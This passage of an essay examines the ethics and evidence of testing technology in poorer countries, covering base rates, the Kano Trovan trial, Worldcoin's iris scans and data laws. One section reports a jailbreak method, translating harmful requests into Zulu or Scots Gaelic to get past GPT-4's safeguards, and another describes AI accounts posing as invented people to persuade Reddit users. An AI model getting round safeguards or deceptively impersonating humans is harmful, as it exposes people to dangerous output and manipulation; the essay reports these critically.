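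Reweighting also works only if several things stay the same. Most obviously, it fails when the study left out a group that exists in the new place, because no choice of weights can supply the effect for that group. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this problem in a Latin American government's system for predicting which children are at risk. The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents when they trained and tested the model, but the government used it to score those children anyway.

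Even a study that includes every group may miss the differences that affect how much the assistant helps. A novice in Nairobi with a coach and a well-stocked pharmacy may gain 8 points from the assistant, while a novice elsewhere with neither may gain nothing. Adding more groups helps only if the researchers have measured those differences.

Measurement methods can also differ between countries. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* explains that rich countries usually photograph the retina with fixed cameras after widening the pupil with drops. In poorer countries, field workers often use handheld cameras without the drops, which reportedly reduces the proportion of usable photographs by about 20%. Reweighting patients by age or severity would not correct for this, because the photographs themselves are different.

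The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, but software changes faster than medicine, and a clinic that installs an assistant now would probably use a newer model with different strengths and faults. Finally, reweighting assumes that one person's result does not depend on how many others have the tool. That may be roughly true of an eye test, but it was not true of Facebook's feed experiment, which hurt newspapers because it changed a whole country's feed at once.

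### Base rates

The base rate is the share of a population that has the condition a system is meant to detect. It can change how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if the system works equally well everywhere.

Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of people who don't (its specificity), giving the other 5% a false alarm. A specialist hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. Village clinics then use it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease.

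| | Hospital (base rate 10%) | Village clinics (base rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 900 of 1,350, or 67% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

With the same software, two in three alarms are correct in the hospital, but fewer than one in six are correct in the villages. If each alarm sends a patient on a day's journey to a specialist, a test that was useful in the hospital could do more harm than good in the villages. Its maker could still truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity in both places.

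The system for scoring children is an example of how this can mislead officials. It predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. Its developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that if one separated child and one non-separated child are picked at random, the model gives the separated child the higher risk score 94% of the time. It does not mean that 94% of the alarms are correct, or that the system finds 94% of the children who are later separated.

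Eticas audited the system and found that, at the threshold in use, it detected 73% of the children who were separated from their families. The system suggested alerts for roughly the 5% of children with the highest scores. That would be about 50 alerts for every 1,000 children, of which only about two would concern a child who was later separated. The other alerts were not all mistakes, because many seriously mistreated children are not removed from their families. But an official who heard "94%" would have badly misunderstood what an alert meant.

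Base rates also vary between groups within the same hospital. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, using 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its alarms were correct for men and 39% for women. A lower death rate among the young women would reduce their share of correct alarms even if the system assessed both sexes equally well. But the audit also found that the system missed a disproportionate number of the young women who were in danger, which a lower base rate cannot explain.

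### Safety in less-resourced languages

A less-resourced language has little digital text for training AI, often regardless of how many people speak it. Developers teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests partly through examples, and if most of these are in English, the chatbots may refuse less reliably in Zulu or Telugu.

An early experiment suggested the problem could be severe. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to GPT-4. By trying several of these languages, they got past its safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models.

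In 2025, government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries reported on broader joint tests, which covered two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. How well the safeguards held up depended on both the language and the kind of harm. The tests also showed that the AI models developers often use to grade answers can be less reliable in some languages than in others. A company could therefore test its chatbot in Swahili and get a reassuring score only because the grader had graded the answers incorrectly.

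A 2025 review by Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues covered nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention.

Speech and face recognition show a similar pattern. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits of commercial services in India, and all three reported much worse performance on Indian faces or voices than on Western test data.

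Developers often lack safety results for some of the languages their users write in. A company may know exactly what share of its users write in Telugu, but if it has tested the chatbot's refusals only in English, it has no Telugu result to include in a weighted average across its users. Telugu users then use the chatbot but contribute almost nothing to the evidence about its safety, unless the company studies their conversations without publishing the results.

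### Persuasion experiments and whom they sample

Researchers have tested influence tools more openly than political consultants have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, each participant rated a position on British policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

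The AI models were more persuasive than every human group. Debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

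AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. When researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

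All the participants were fluent in English and had signed up with Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. Hackenburg and colleagues mention India and Brazil as countries where political campaigns make heavy use of messaging apps, but they did not run experiments there. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In those experiments too, AI persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

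That similarity is some reason to expect AI to persuade people in other countries in the same way. But the United States, Canada, Poland and Britain are all fairly rich, and people there can find a lot of political information in their main language.

Reweighting this evidence can correct for only some of the differences between the people studied and people in other countries. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively unfavourable to a position and 3.7 points among those who started out relatively favourable. If those numbers held elsewhere, a researcher could reweight them to estimate the advantage in a country where more people opposed the position. But the researcher could not use the same data to adjust for people who speak no English, would never join a paid survey, or get their political news in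 voice messages from relatives.

The setting would also differ. The conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. Voters who receive an unexpected WhatsApp message may ignore it, and those who reply may not read 300 words at a time. If they don't, the result for short messages is probably the better guide.

In the experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their conversation partner was giving them false information. If a model makes more mistakes in a less-resourced language but writes it just as fluently, it might persuade speakers of that language equally well while leaving them worse informed, though the experiments did not test this.

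These studies recruited consenting participants, mostly in countries with working ethics committees. This is nearly the reverse of the testing-ground story, because much of the public evidence about AI persuasion comes from rich countries, while campaigns can already use the same models anywhere.

### Who holds the unpublished results

Companies, governments and funders hold most of the remaining evidence. Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 audits and found only three led by a platform (Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn), although large platforms constantly experiment on their users. Outsiders know the results of Meta's experiments with advertiser verification because journalists obtained its internal documents. Facebook described the results of its six-country feed test in a few sentences and published no data that would let anyone check them. OpenAI holds the figures on how Indians used its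 cheaper subscription.

Governments can be just as secretive. Eticas delivered its audit of the system for scoring children in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released the report. A ministry and an international funder have therefore known about the faults for more than six years, while the families have had no way to find out. Eticas still cannot name the country because of its confidentiality obligations. It does not know whether anyone followed its recommendations, and assumes the system is still running. A second audit, of another programme's algorithm for matching unemployed people to jobs, also remains unpublished.

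A company has more reason to publish a trial that went well than one that went badly, so its published results will tend to be better than its results as a whole. The two Kenyan studies are an encouraging exception to the usual secrecy. Both reported that patients had not clearly benefited, even though OpenAI paid for one of them and Penda built the tool.

Medicine has a partial remedy for selective publication, which is to register trials publicly. The Thai eye study, the Kenyan trial and the Nigerian experiment were all registered this way. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists and ask what happened to it, though it does not force anyone to publish. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot on users in one country generally has no such registry, so outsiders may never learn of the experiment if the company drops it.

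Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some material private. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts because these often contained personal information and because someone could train a more persuasive AI on conversations labelled with their persuasive effect. But they released their measurements, code and 24 sample conversations, which is enough to check the reported results. A company could do the same with a trial in India or Kenya, so the need to protect users' conversations is a poor excuse for withholding the results.

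## When testing abroad wrongs the people tested on

A company could publish every result of its trials in Kenya or India and still have treated the people in them badly. The argument that it wronged them usually has four premises:

- Risk: the people tested on bear a risk that authorities elsewhere would refuse to allow.
- Consent: they have not validly agreed to bear it.
- Benefit: the gains go mainly to other people.
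- Reliance: the tester relies on their lack of protection.

The conclusion is that the tester wrongs the people tested on, whether or not anyone is hurt. A trial can be wrong even if some of the premises are false, because experimenting on people without their consent is usually wrong, wherever it happens and whoever benefits.

Reliance is easier to establish than the selection condition. A company may choose a country for its climate or its patients, and then skip a safeguard because nobody there will insist on it. The company has then taken advantage of weak oversight, even though that was not why it chose the country.

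### Pfizer's meningitis trial in Kano

People have argued about trials abroad longest in medicine, and the best-known case is from Nigeria. In early 1996 an epidemic of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, broke out in the northern state of Kano. The American drug company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital there and ran a trial of an experimental antibiotic, Trovan, with about 200 children. Half received Trovan and half an established drug, ceftriaxone. Five children in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group died.

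The families later claimed that no one had obtained their informed consent and that the trial had caused the 11 deaths and many serious injuries, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in USA)*. They also said Pfizer had given the ceftriaxone group too low a dose and had not told them that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment free in the same hospital. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said parents had agreed orally after nurses explained the trial.

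There is less doubt that the trial lacked ethical review. Pfizer had a letter of approval purportedly from the hospital's ethics committee, but the hospital had no such committee at the time, and a Nigerian doctor later admitted to writing the letter after the trial. A Nigerian government panel concluded that Pfizer had run "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug". The Washington Post obtained the panel's report in 2006.

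Pfizer's best defence is that refusing a trial can lead to deaths. About 10% of known patients died in the Nigerian epidemic as a whole, compared with 5.5% of the children in the trial. The comparison is rough because the children in the trial may have been less ill or received closer attention. The bigger problem for Pfizer is that, if the families are right, the children could have had free treatment without joining the trial. In that case, cancelling the trial would have led to few extra deaths, and Pfizer could have explained it properly without causing any.

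The case is less clear on the other premises. American regulators never approved Trovan for children, and later restricted its use in adults because it could damage the liver. They did not forbid all trials of new antibiotics in children, but an American hospital would have refused a trial without ethical review. Kano's children could have gained from the research, since meningitis returns there often and a pill is easier to give than an injection, although Pfizer expected to make most of its money in rich countries. Pfizer also had a good medical reason to choose Kano, because the United States had no such epidemic. So there is no proof that it chose Nigeria for its weak oversight, but it relied on that weakness to start within weeks, without a review that anyone could have checked.

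The families then struggled to get a hearing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in Nigeria)* describes severe delays in the Nigerian courts. In 2009 an American appeals court allowed the families to sue in the United States. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, lists the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki among the texts the court cited. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that such experiments by private companies, "though deplorable", broke no international law the families could enforce (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Nigerians can sue Pfizer in US courts, rule appeals judges* (2009)).

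The parties settled in 2011, fifteen years after the drug trial, so no court decided what the parents had been told. *Informed consent*, an article in a human rights journal, argued that American courts could enforce drug companies' obligations abroad better than an international tribunal or a single global code. The Supreme Court has since made such lawsuits much harder to bring.

### What research ethics now requires

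The 2024 revision of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, covers most of the argument's premises. Ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country must approve an international trial. Participants must give free and informed consent. Researchers may study people in a particularly vulnerable situation only if the research responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Before a trial starts, the sponsor must arrange for participants to keep getting a treatment that turns out to help them. These rules also apply during an epidemic.

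The Kano trial would satisfy the requirement of local need but not that of ethical review. Drug companies have a practical reason to follow the Declaration, because regulators in rich countries can reject data from a foreign trial that ignored it.

Schroeder and her colleagues, who set out the criteria for ethics dumping, also helped to write a global code of conduct for research in poorer places. It advises against research there that a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict, but allows exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries do not have. It also states that illiteracy or a language barrier does not justify telling people less.

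The exceptions exist for good reason. By the mid-1990s, doctors knew that a long course of the drug AZT cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV by about two thirds, but most clinics in Africa and Asia could not afford it. Researchers therefore tested a short, cheap course there against a placebo, although no American ethics committee would have let them give American women a placebo. Critics accused them of a double standard. Defenders replied that women in these countries were otherwise getting no treatment, and that comparison with a placebo would quickly show whether the short course was better than nothing. The trial in Thailand found that the short course halved transmission.

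Edward Mbidde, who chaired Uganda's AIDS research committee, told foreign critics that these were Ugandan studies, carried out by Ugandans for the good of their own people. His reply is the most convincing form of the objection from paternalism, because the critics were trying to protect Ugandans from research that Ugandan scientists wanted and Ugandan mothers needed. The trials were harder to defend on consent, since reporters found women in Ivory Coast who had not understood that they might receive a placebo. Still, the trials aimed to find a treatment for the participants' own countries. A trial that a rich country would forbid therefore deserves close scrutiny, but it is not necessarily wrong.

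None of these standards binds a company that is testing software outside medical research.

### Consent and benefit, one at a time

Suppose a company has an untested app that recommends what to spray on maize based on photos of the leaves. Bad advice could ruin a family's harvest. The company tries the app in two similar villages and lets both keep it for free afterwards. It explains the danger to the farmers in the first village, who agree to take part, but tells those in the second that the app is already proven. Both villages gain the same amount on average. The company has still wronged the second village, however large the gain, because it took away the farmers' choice about whether to risk their harvests.

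Now suppose the company is honest in both villages, and every farmer agrees to the trial. One village keeps the app afterwards, while the other loses it on the last day, as its farmers knew they would. The company then sells the improved version to large farms abroad. The farmers in the second village accepted these terms because no agricultural adviser ever visits them, and one season of uncertain advice was better than none. If the company wronged them, it did so by using their lack of alternatives to give them a worse deal than it could easily have offered.

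The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined deals like the second one in *Exploitation* (1996). He argued that one person can exploit another even when both agree and gain. He considered a deal exploitative if its terms are unfair, and suggested comparing them with the terms people would reach in a competitive market, where nobody is desperate or ignorant.

Wertheimer also saw a difficulty. The company was free to stay at home, which would have left the farmers worse off and given nobody grounds for complaint. It seems odd that the company does something worse by offering them a deal they prefer to nothing.

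One answer is that people take on duties when they deal with someone. A sailor may have no duty to go to sea, but if he finds a drowning man there, he may not demand the man's house in return for rescuing him. Another answer is that there are usually more than two choices. Suppose a regulator requires the company to leave the app with the farmers after the trial. If the company would still run the trial, the rule makes the farmers better off. If it would cancel, the farmers lose whatever they would have gained from the trial, and Wertheimer was right to warn that a ban on exploitation can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

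His puzzle, though, applies only to deals where consent is valid and nobody outside the deal gets hurt. Many disputed trials don't meet both conditions.

### What World told the people it scanned

World, which was called Worldcoin until 2024, offers people a way to prove online that they are human. Its workers scan people's eyes with a sphere called the Orb. Software turns each iris pattern into a code and uses it to check whether the person has signed up before. People have usually received cryptocurrency tokens in return for the scan. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the project.

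The early recruits were literally test subjects. According to the judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025), the company told Kenya's data regulator in 2022 that it was in a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". In April 2022, BuzzFeed News reported that the company had stored almost half a million iris scans to train its algorithms. The company was also testing different ways of paying people, and its chief executive, Alex Blania, said it wanted to see how Orbs performed in Kenya's heat and Norway's cold.

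In its contract, the company told the freelance workers who operated the Orbs to think of themselves as product testers, but the people they scanned often heard something else. Kudzanayi, a 32-year-old truck driver who needed money, got a voucher for $20 worth of a currency that did not yet exist, after an operator boasted that it would rise by 500%. Months later he called the operators thieves. The company's marketing rules barred operators from describing the currency as a great investment, but one operator said that a company representative had advised, "Just tell people it's free money." Operators normally earned $3 for each person they signed up and could lose their Orb if they missed their targets, so they had little reason to slow down and explain.

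The company disclosed that it would use the scans to train its software, but the consent form was in English. Elias Okwara of the digital rights group Access Now pointed out that most Kenyans speak Kiswahili. Under the code that Schroeder's group helped write, a language barrier would not have been an excuse.

MIT Technology Review found much the same in Indonesia. A passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* describes Worldcoin representatives who came to villages in West Java for a day or two, offered cash or AirPods, sometimes paid local officials, and said little about what they really wanted. Steyerl's *Common Sensing* recounts that the magazine also found Worldcoin was collecting more biometric information than it acknowledged.

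The company replied that it would soon offer the privacy form in six languages. It promised to delete the images once its algorithms were good enough, but gave no date. It also said that "missteps are to be expected" because it had not yet launched. That is a reasonable defence of a faulty Orb, but it hardly excuses a faulty explanation, because a company can translate a form before it scans anyone.

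World meets the learning condition more clearly than almost any other case in the public record. It is less clear whether it chose countries for their weak oversight. It scanned people in Germany, Norway and France as well as in Kenya and Zimbabwe, and said it wanted a sample of countries that would represent the world. It also said it always checked the law before entering a country, but Kenya's data commissioner told BuzzFeed News that her office had not known about the scans.

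### The Kenyan case

Kenya has the most detailed official record. By August 2023 more than 350,000 Kenyans had registered, about a quarter of the project's users worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. CIPIT writes that they registered within a week of the launch, but it also dates the first data collection to May 2021, so the total had probably been growing for two years.

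The regulator discovered the project in March 2022. In June it told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data until 60 days had passed or it had given a clear legal basis. In September the company's lawyers wrote that it would go ahead. The High Court later called this "utter defiance". That seems harsh, because the 60 days had ended three weeks before the letter. The company's conduct in 2023 is harder to defend. On 30 May the regulator told it to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. The company disputed the regulator's reading of the law, and Orbs were scanning large crowds in Nairobi by the end of July.

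The government suspended the project in early August. Regulators said getting consent in return for money "borders on inducement", and a court stopped further data processing until it could hear the case (JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)). In September the regulator cancelled the company's registrations.

In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had acted unlawfully. It had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and there was no evidence that it had met the conditions for sending the data abroad. The court also found the consent invalid because the disclosures were vague and operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The judge added that the company was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens", which were worth about $50 per person.

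The company had argued that taking part was voluntary and informed, and that it had submitted a risk assessment in June 2022. It also denied paying anyone in ordinary currency, but that is a weak defense because people could sell the tokens once trading began.

The part of the ruling about payment is open to objection, because fifty dollars was a useful sum to many of the people who queued, and a person can sensibly want it more than the privacy of an iris pattern. If payment alone made consent invalid, most paid volunteers in medical research would not have consented either. Wertheimer, who also wrote about clinical research, thought that a generous offer does not coerce anyone, although it can be a problem if it stops people from weighing the risks. Critics can also fault the company whether or not it pays, either for buying people's consent or for taking something valuable for nothing.

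The charge of paternalism has some force here even though the critics were local, because none of the five organisations that brought the case, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, had to live on a truck driver's earnings. But the charge does not affect the court's other findings. If an operator accepted the terms on a person's phone and that person never saw them, he made no choice for anyone to respect. Requiring a clear explanation is not paternalistic, because it leaves the decision to him.

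Amnesty International Kenya's *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin’s Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025) welcomed the judgment and accused the company of targeting vulnerable communities. The judgment barred World from collecting data without an adequate risk assessment or with consent obtained in exchange for tokens, but did not ban the company permanently.

The court also gave the company seven days to erase the data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026, more than eight months later (Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026)). Deleting the data removed much of the risk to Kenyans, but the order covered only personal data, so the company could keep any software improvements and knowledge it had gained from the scans.

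### Orders in other countries

By the end of 2025, authorities in at least nine other places had acted against the project.

| Place | Date | Action | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Temporary halt to collection | Poor information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop scanning | Excessive collection of face and iris images |
| South Korea | September 2024 | Fine | Inadequate notice and transfers abroad |
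| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | Order to provide proper deletion | Storage of iris codes |
| Brazil | January 2025 | Ban on paying for scans | Effect of payment on consent |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Registration suspended | Suspicious activity and irregular registration |
| Philippines | September 2025 | Order to stop all data processing | Payment, poor information, excessive collection |
| Colombia | October 2025 | Order to close the operation | Invalid consent |
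| Thailand | November 2025 | Order to stop and delete data | Scans in exchange for tokens |

These orders only partly support the premise about risk. Rich places did reject the company's practices, but Spain acted seven months after Kenya, and most of the others acted only after the scans had been going on for some time, so the company was not exporting a practice that Europe had already banned. Payment was a bigger issue in Kenya, Brazil, the Philippines and Thailand than in Spain or Bavaria, probably because the same tokens are worth more to someone with a low income.

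Even in a rich country with strong institutions, people can be vulnerable to offers of cash. In Singapore, migrant workers made up most of the queue for eye scans at one shopping mall when reporters visited on six days in May and June 2024 (The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*). An agent helped each of them open an account, and one worker said they each received about $45 in cash.

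Indonesia ordered the suspension because of public reports of suspicious activity and called in two local companies to explain themselves, according to Infobank News (2025). The government described the suspension as preventive, so it does not establish that the project harmed anyone.

The 66-page Philippine order, summarised in BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, dealt more fully with the substance. The National Privacy Commission found that the tokens had put people under "undue financial pressure", and one user swore that money was the only reason for signing up. People received a 29-page technical privacy notice immediately before the scan. The company said that its Orbs deleted images within seconds, but the commission found that it had offered no technical proof and that one of its own forms mentioned keeping image data for up to ten years. *Philippines orders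 Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that the commission also accused the company of exploiting people's poverty.

The company said it would ask the commission to reconsider. It argued that it had spent a year on compliance and that the commission had changed its position under new leadership. It also warned that the ban could deny millions of Filipinos protection against scams and identity theft (Daily Tribune, 2025). More than 1,000 Filipinos worked on the project, according to Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project*.

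The jobs and payments were real, and people who lost them had reason to be angry. The protection against fraud is less certain, because proof that someone is human helps only where banks and websites ask for it, and a real human can still commit fraud. In any case, these benefits are reasons for the company to fix its terms. It could have done so without taking away anyone's job or protection from fraud, by offering a shorter notice in plain language, giving people a day to think, and showing the regulator how the Orb deletes images.

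The Philippine case also raises the objection that governments are entitled to host trials if they want to. BitPinas' *NPC Commissioner Shares Cease-and-Desist Order vs. Tools for Humanity Over World App* reports that the country's technology ministry was announcing a partnership with the company as the commission's order became public. A foreign critic who objected to the project on Filipinos' behalf would have contradicted a minister of their elected government.

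A government's invitation can make a trial lawful, and it can reflect a fair judgement that the country needs the technology, as Uganda's support for the AZT trials did. But the Philippine government held two positions at once, so the company could not have decided what to do by deferring to it. A minister also cannot agree to an eye scan on another person's behalf. Utah's government invited trials of AI prescriptions, but each patient still chooses whether to take part. An invitation also counts for less if officials gain personally, which is why the reported payments in Indonesian villages are troubling.

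### Who gained from World's tests

Fortune (2023) reported that Americans could not receive the tokens in 2023 because of regulatory concerns. World launched in the United States, with tokens, on 1 May 2025, after the government had become friendlier to cryptocurrency. Indonesia suspended its registration three days later, and the Kenyan judgment came the day after that. The American launch meets the transfer condition, because the company brought Americans a system it had developed partly with scans from poorer countries. American rules also kept the tokens out of one rich country for years, which is partial evidence of selection. But the company offered the tokens in Germany too, so it did not need weak oversight to offer them.

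The early recruits took more of the risk. In 2021 and 2022 the company stored people's iris images to train its software. By the time Americans were joining in large numbers, it said the Orb sent the images to the user's own phone and then deleted them. If that is true, Americans got a safer product partly because of what the company learned from Kenyans and Indonesians.

It is less clear that the benefits went mainly to others. Blania said the company expected to make money mainly from a rise in the price of its tokens, which the people it scanned could also hold. Someone who received 25 tokens at the launch in July 2023, when they traded at a little over $2, had about $50. The recruits could also use the identity system, at least until their governments stopped it. They got a better deal than the villagers who lost their maize app.

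The largest gains will probably still go elsewhere. In July 2026 the project's foundation raised $52 million from investors to expand the system on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). The people who use these services most are in richer countries. A villager in West Java who received a small payment in 2021 has no share in the company, although the company would have had less to sell without scans like hers.

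The case against World's early tests therefore depends mostly on consent. Nobody has shown that the stored scans leaked or were misused, and whether the gains were divided fairly is debatable. But many of the people scanned didn't know they were helping to train a recognition system, and some did not accept the terms themselves. The lack of proper consent was enough to wrong them, as it was for the farmers who heard the app was already proven.

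### Trials that the subjects do not know about

The subjects of an influence-tool test often don't know that anything is being done to them. The parents in Kano knew that their children were receiving medicine, and people who looked into an Orb knew that it was scanning their eyes. But a voter who sees two posts about crime cannot tell that a consultant is comparing them, and a user whose chatbot has become more flattering has no reason to suspect an experiment.

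Companies usually answer that users agreed when they accepted the terms of service. In January 2012 Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw, to see whether their own posts would become more cheerful or gloomy. The effect was tiny, but the study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014 because the company had treated acceptance of its general terms as consent. That would not meet the standard of the Kenyan judgment, which requires specific consent for each use of the data.

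Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI persuasion on paid volunteers who had agreed to take part. Some researchers argue, however, that asking first would ruin the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and abandoned their plan to publish after users complained. They were right that people behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. But patients also behave differently when they know they might be taking a placebo, and doctors still ask for their consent.

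Individual consent would not solve the whole problem, because an election binds everyone. Suppose 10,000 voters sign a clear consent form and talk to a persuasive chatbot, and 300 of them switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the trial would reverse the result if the first candidate would otherwise have won by 500. Millions of people who never consented to the trial would then live under a government elected because of it.

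On its own, this argument would also rule out ordinary canvassing, which changes results too. But influencing an election is not wrong in itself, and nobody thinks canvassers need permission from their opponents' supporters. Canvassers say which side they are on, their opponents can answer them, and the party that sent them has to face the same voters again. A foreign company testing covert messages avoids all of this. It may not care who wins, and in that case it has no reason to stop a test that is going badly for the country, as long as the results are useful to its next client.

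The two other objections are also weaker here than in medicine. Refusing to test a new antibiotic may leave sick children without treatment, but it is hard to name anyone who would suffer because a consultant didn't run a covert experiment on voters. A host government's approval can even make things worse, because the government is usually competing in the election. A health ministry may welcome a vaccine trial for its citizens' benefit, but a president who welcomes a test of political messages before a vote is probably trying to win it.

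Compensation would also be much harder. Pfizer could eventually pay the families of particular children, but nobody could list all the victims of a covert election test, because they would include people who never saw a message.

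## Rules that could protect people wherever testing happens

Compensation cannot help people who never learn that someone tested a product on them, so the most useful rules apply before a trial begins. Some of these rules apply only within one country. A company that dislikes a Kenyan privacy law, for example, can test in a neighbouring country. Other rules still apply when the trial moves, because they govern the company in its home country, the project's funding or the evidence the product needs for approval.

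### Data protection in Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, the year after Raila Odinga had complained that the country had no such law. The Act resembles European law and covers foreign companies that use the data of people in Kenya. Queffurus (2021), in *Kenyan independence*, argues that it probably outlawed much of the political targeting that was legal in 2013 and 2017, because campaigns now generally need people to opt in. But the article also warns that campaigns could exploit a broad exception for the public interest, and that the law's effect would depend on how independently the new data commissioner enforced it. (Its publisher, the law firm Leigh Day, represents Kenyans in English courts.)

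The Act's fines are small. For each penalty notice, the commissioner can fine a company up to five million shillings (less than $40,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For World, which had registered 350,000 Kenyans, the maximum is about 11 cents per person. Orders to stop using data or delete it, which is how Kenya dealt with World, threaten companies much more than the fines do.

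Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the data regulator fine a major company 2% of its annual revenue or ten million naira, whichever is higher. In July 2024 the country's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million, partly for treating Nigerians' data worse than that of people in countries with similar laws. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The data regulator separately demanded $32.8 million from Meta over targeted advertising without consent, and the two settled that October.

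A regulator also needs money to use its powers. Few data authorities in poorer countries could afford an investigation as large as Britain's search of SCL's computers. Nigeria saves money by licensing private firms to audit companies' use of data, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Nigerians were still badly protected in October 2026, according to *Nigeria's AI Ambitions vs. The Regulatory Void* (Abiola, 2026). The article's example is a 2025 Facebook campaign in which scammers added a cloned voice to a real video of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse. The fake Otse promised up to $1,000 a month for chatting online, and the scammers took viewers' personal information and savings. Fraud was already a crime and Nigeria had a data law, so "void" is too strong a word. The harder problem was finding the scammers, and a rule like Taiwan's, which makes Facebook verify its advertisers,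 would probably help more than a general AI law.

Data laws also leave a gap that more funding would not close, because they regulate how a company uses personal information and only indirectly how it influences people. Suppose a chatbot company has valid permission to use Kenyans' conversations to improve its service. If it then makes the chatbot more flattering for half of those users to test whether they stay longer, the data commissioner may have little basis for objecting.

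### When the law follows the company home

British regulators could act against SCL because it was a British company, even when the people affected lived elsewhere. David Carroll, an American academic, asked SCL for the data it held on him. SCL replied that he had no more right to it under British law than a Taliban fighter in a cave in Afghanistan. The Information Commissioner's Office disagreed and ordered SCL to comply. SCL did not, so the regulator prosecuted, and in January 2019 a court fined SCL Elections £15,000.

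The ruling against SCL's argument matters more than the fine, because a Kenyan or Nigerian voter could have made the same request. EU law likewise protects people anywhere when a company based in the EU uses their data, and it allows fines of up to 4% of the company's worldwide revenue.

However, a data regulator can deal only with data, so it had no power over the bribery sting in St Kitts or the violent video in Nigeria. The British government's Insolvency Service came closer to punishing such conduct. In 2020 Alexander Nix agreed not to run a British company for seven years, after the agency found that he had allowed SCL to offer "potentially unethical services", including bribery stings and campaigns to discourage voting. Because the finding was about what the company had offered its clients, the authorities did not have to prove what it had done to voters.

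A company can escape its home regulator by moving, as SCL planned to do with its data, or by closing. SCL Elections was already insolvent when the court fined it.

People harmed abroad can also try suing in the company's home courts. Queffurus suggests this route for Kenyans, but it is hard. In a case the article mentions, workers on a Kenyan tea plantation who were attacked after the 2007 election sued Unilever in London, and English judges found no arguable case that the British parent company was responsible. Britain's Supreme Court has since been more open to such claims, and let Zambian villagers and Nigerian communities proceed against parent companies over pollution.

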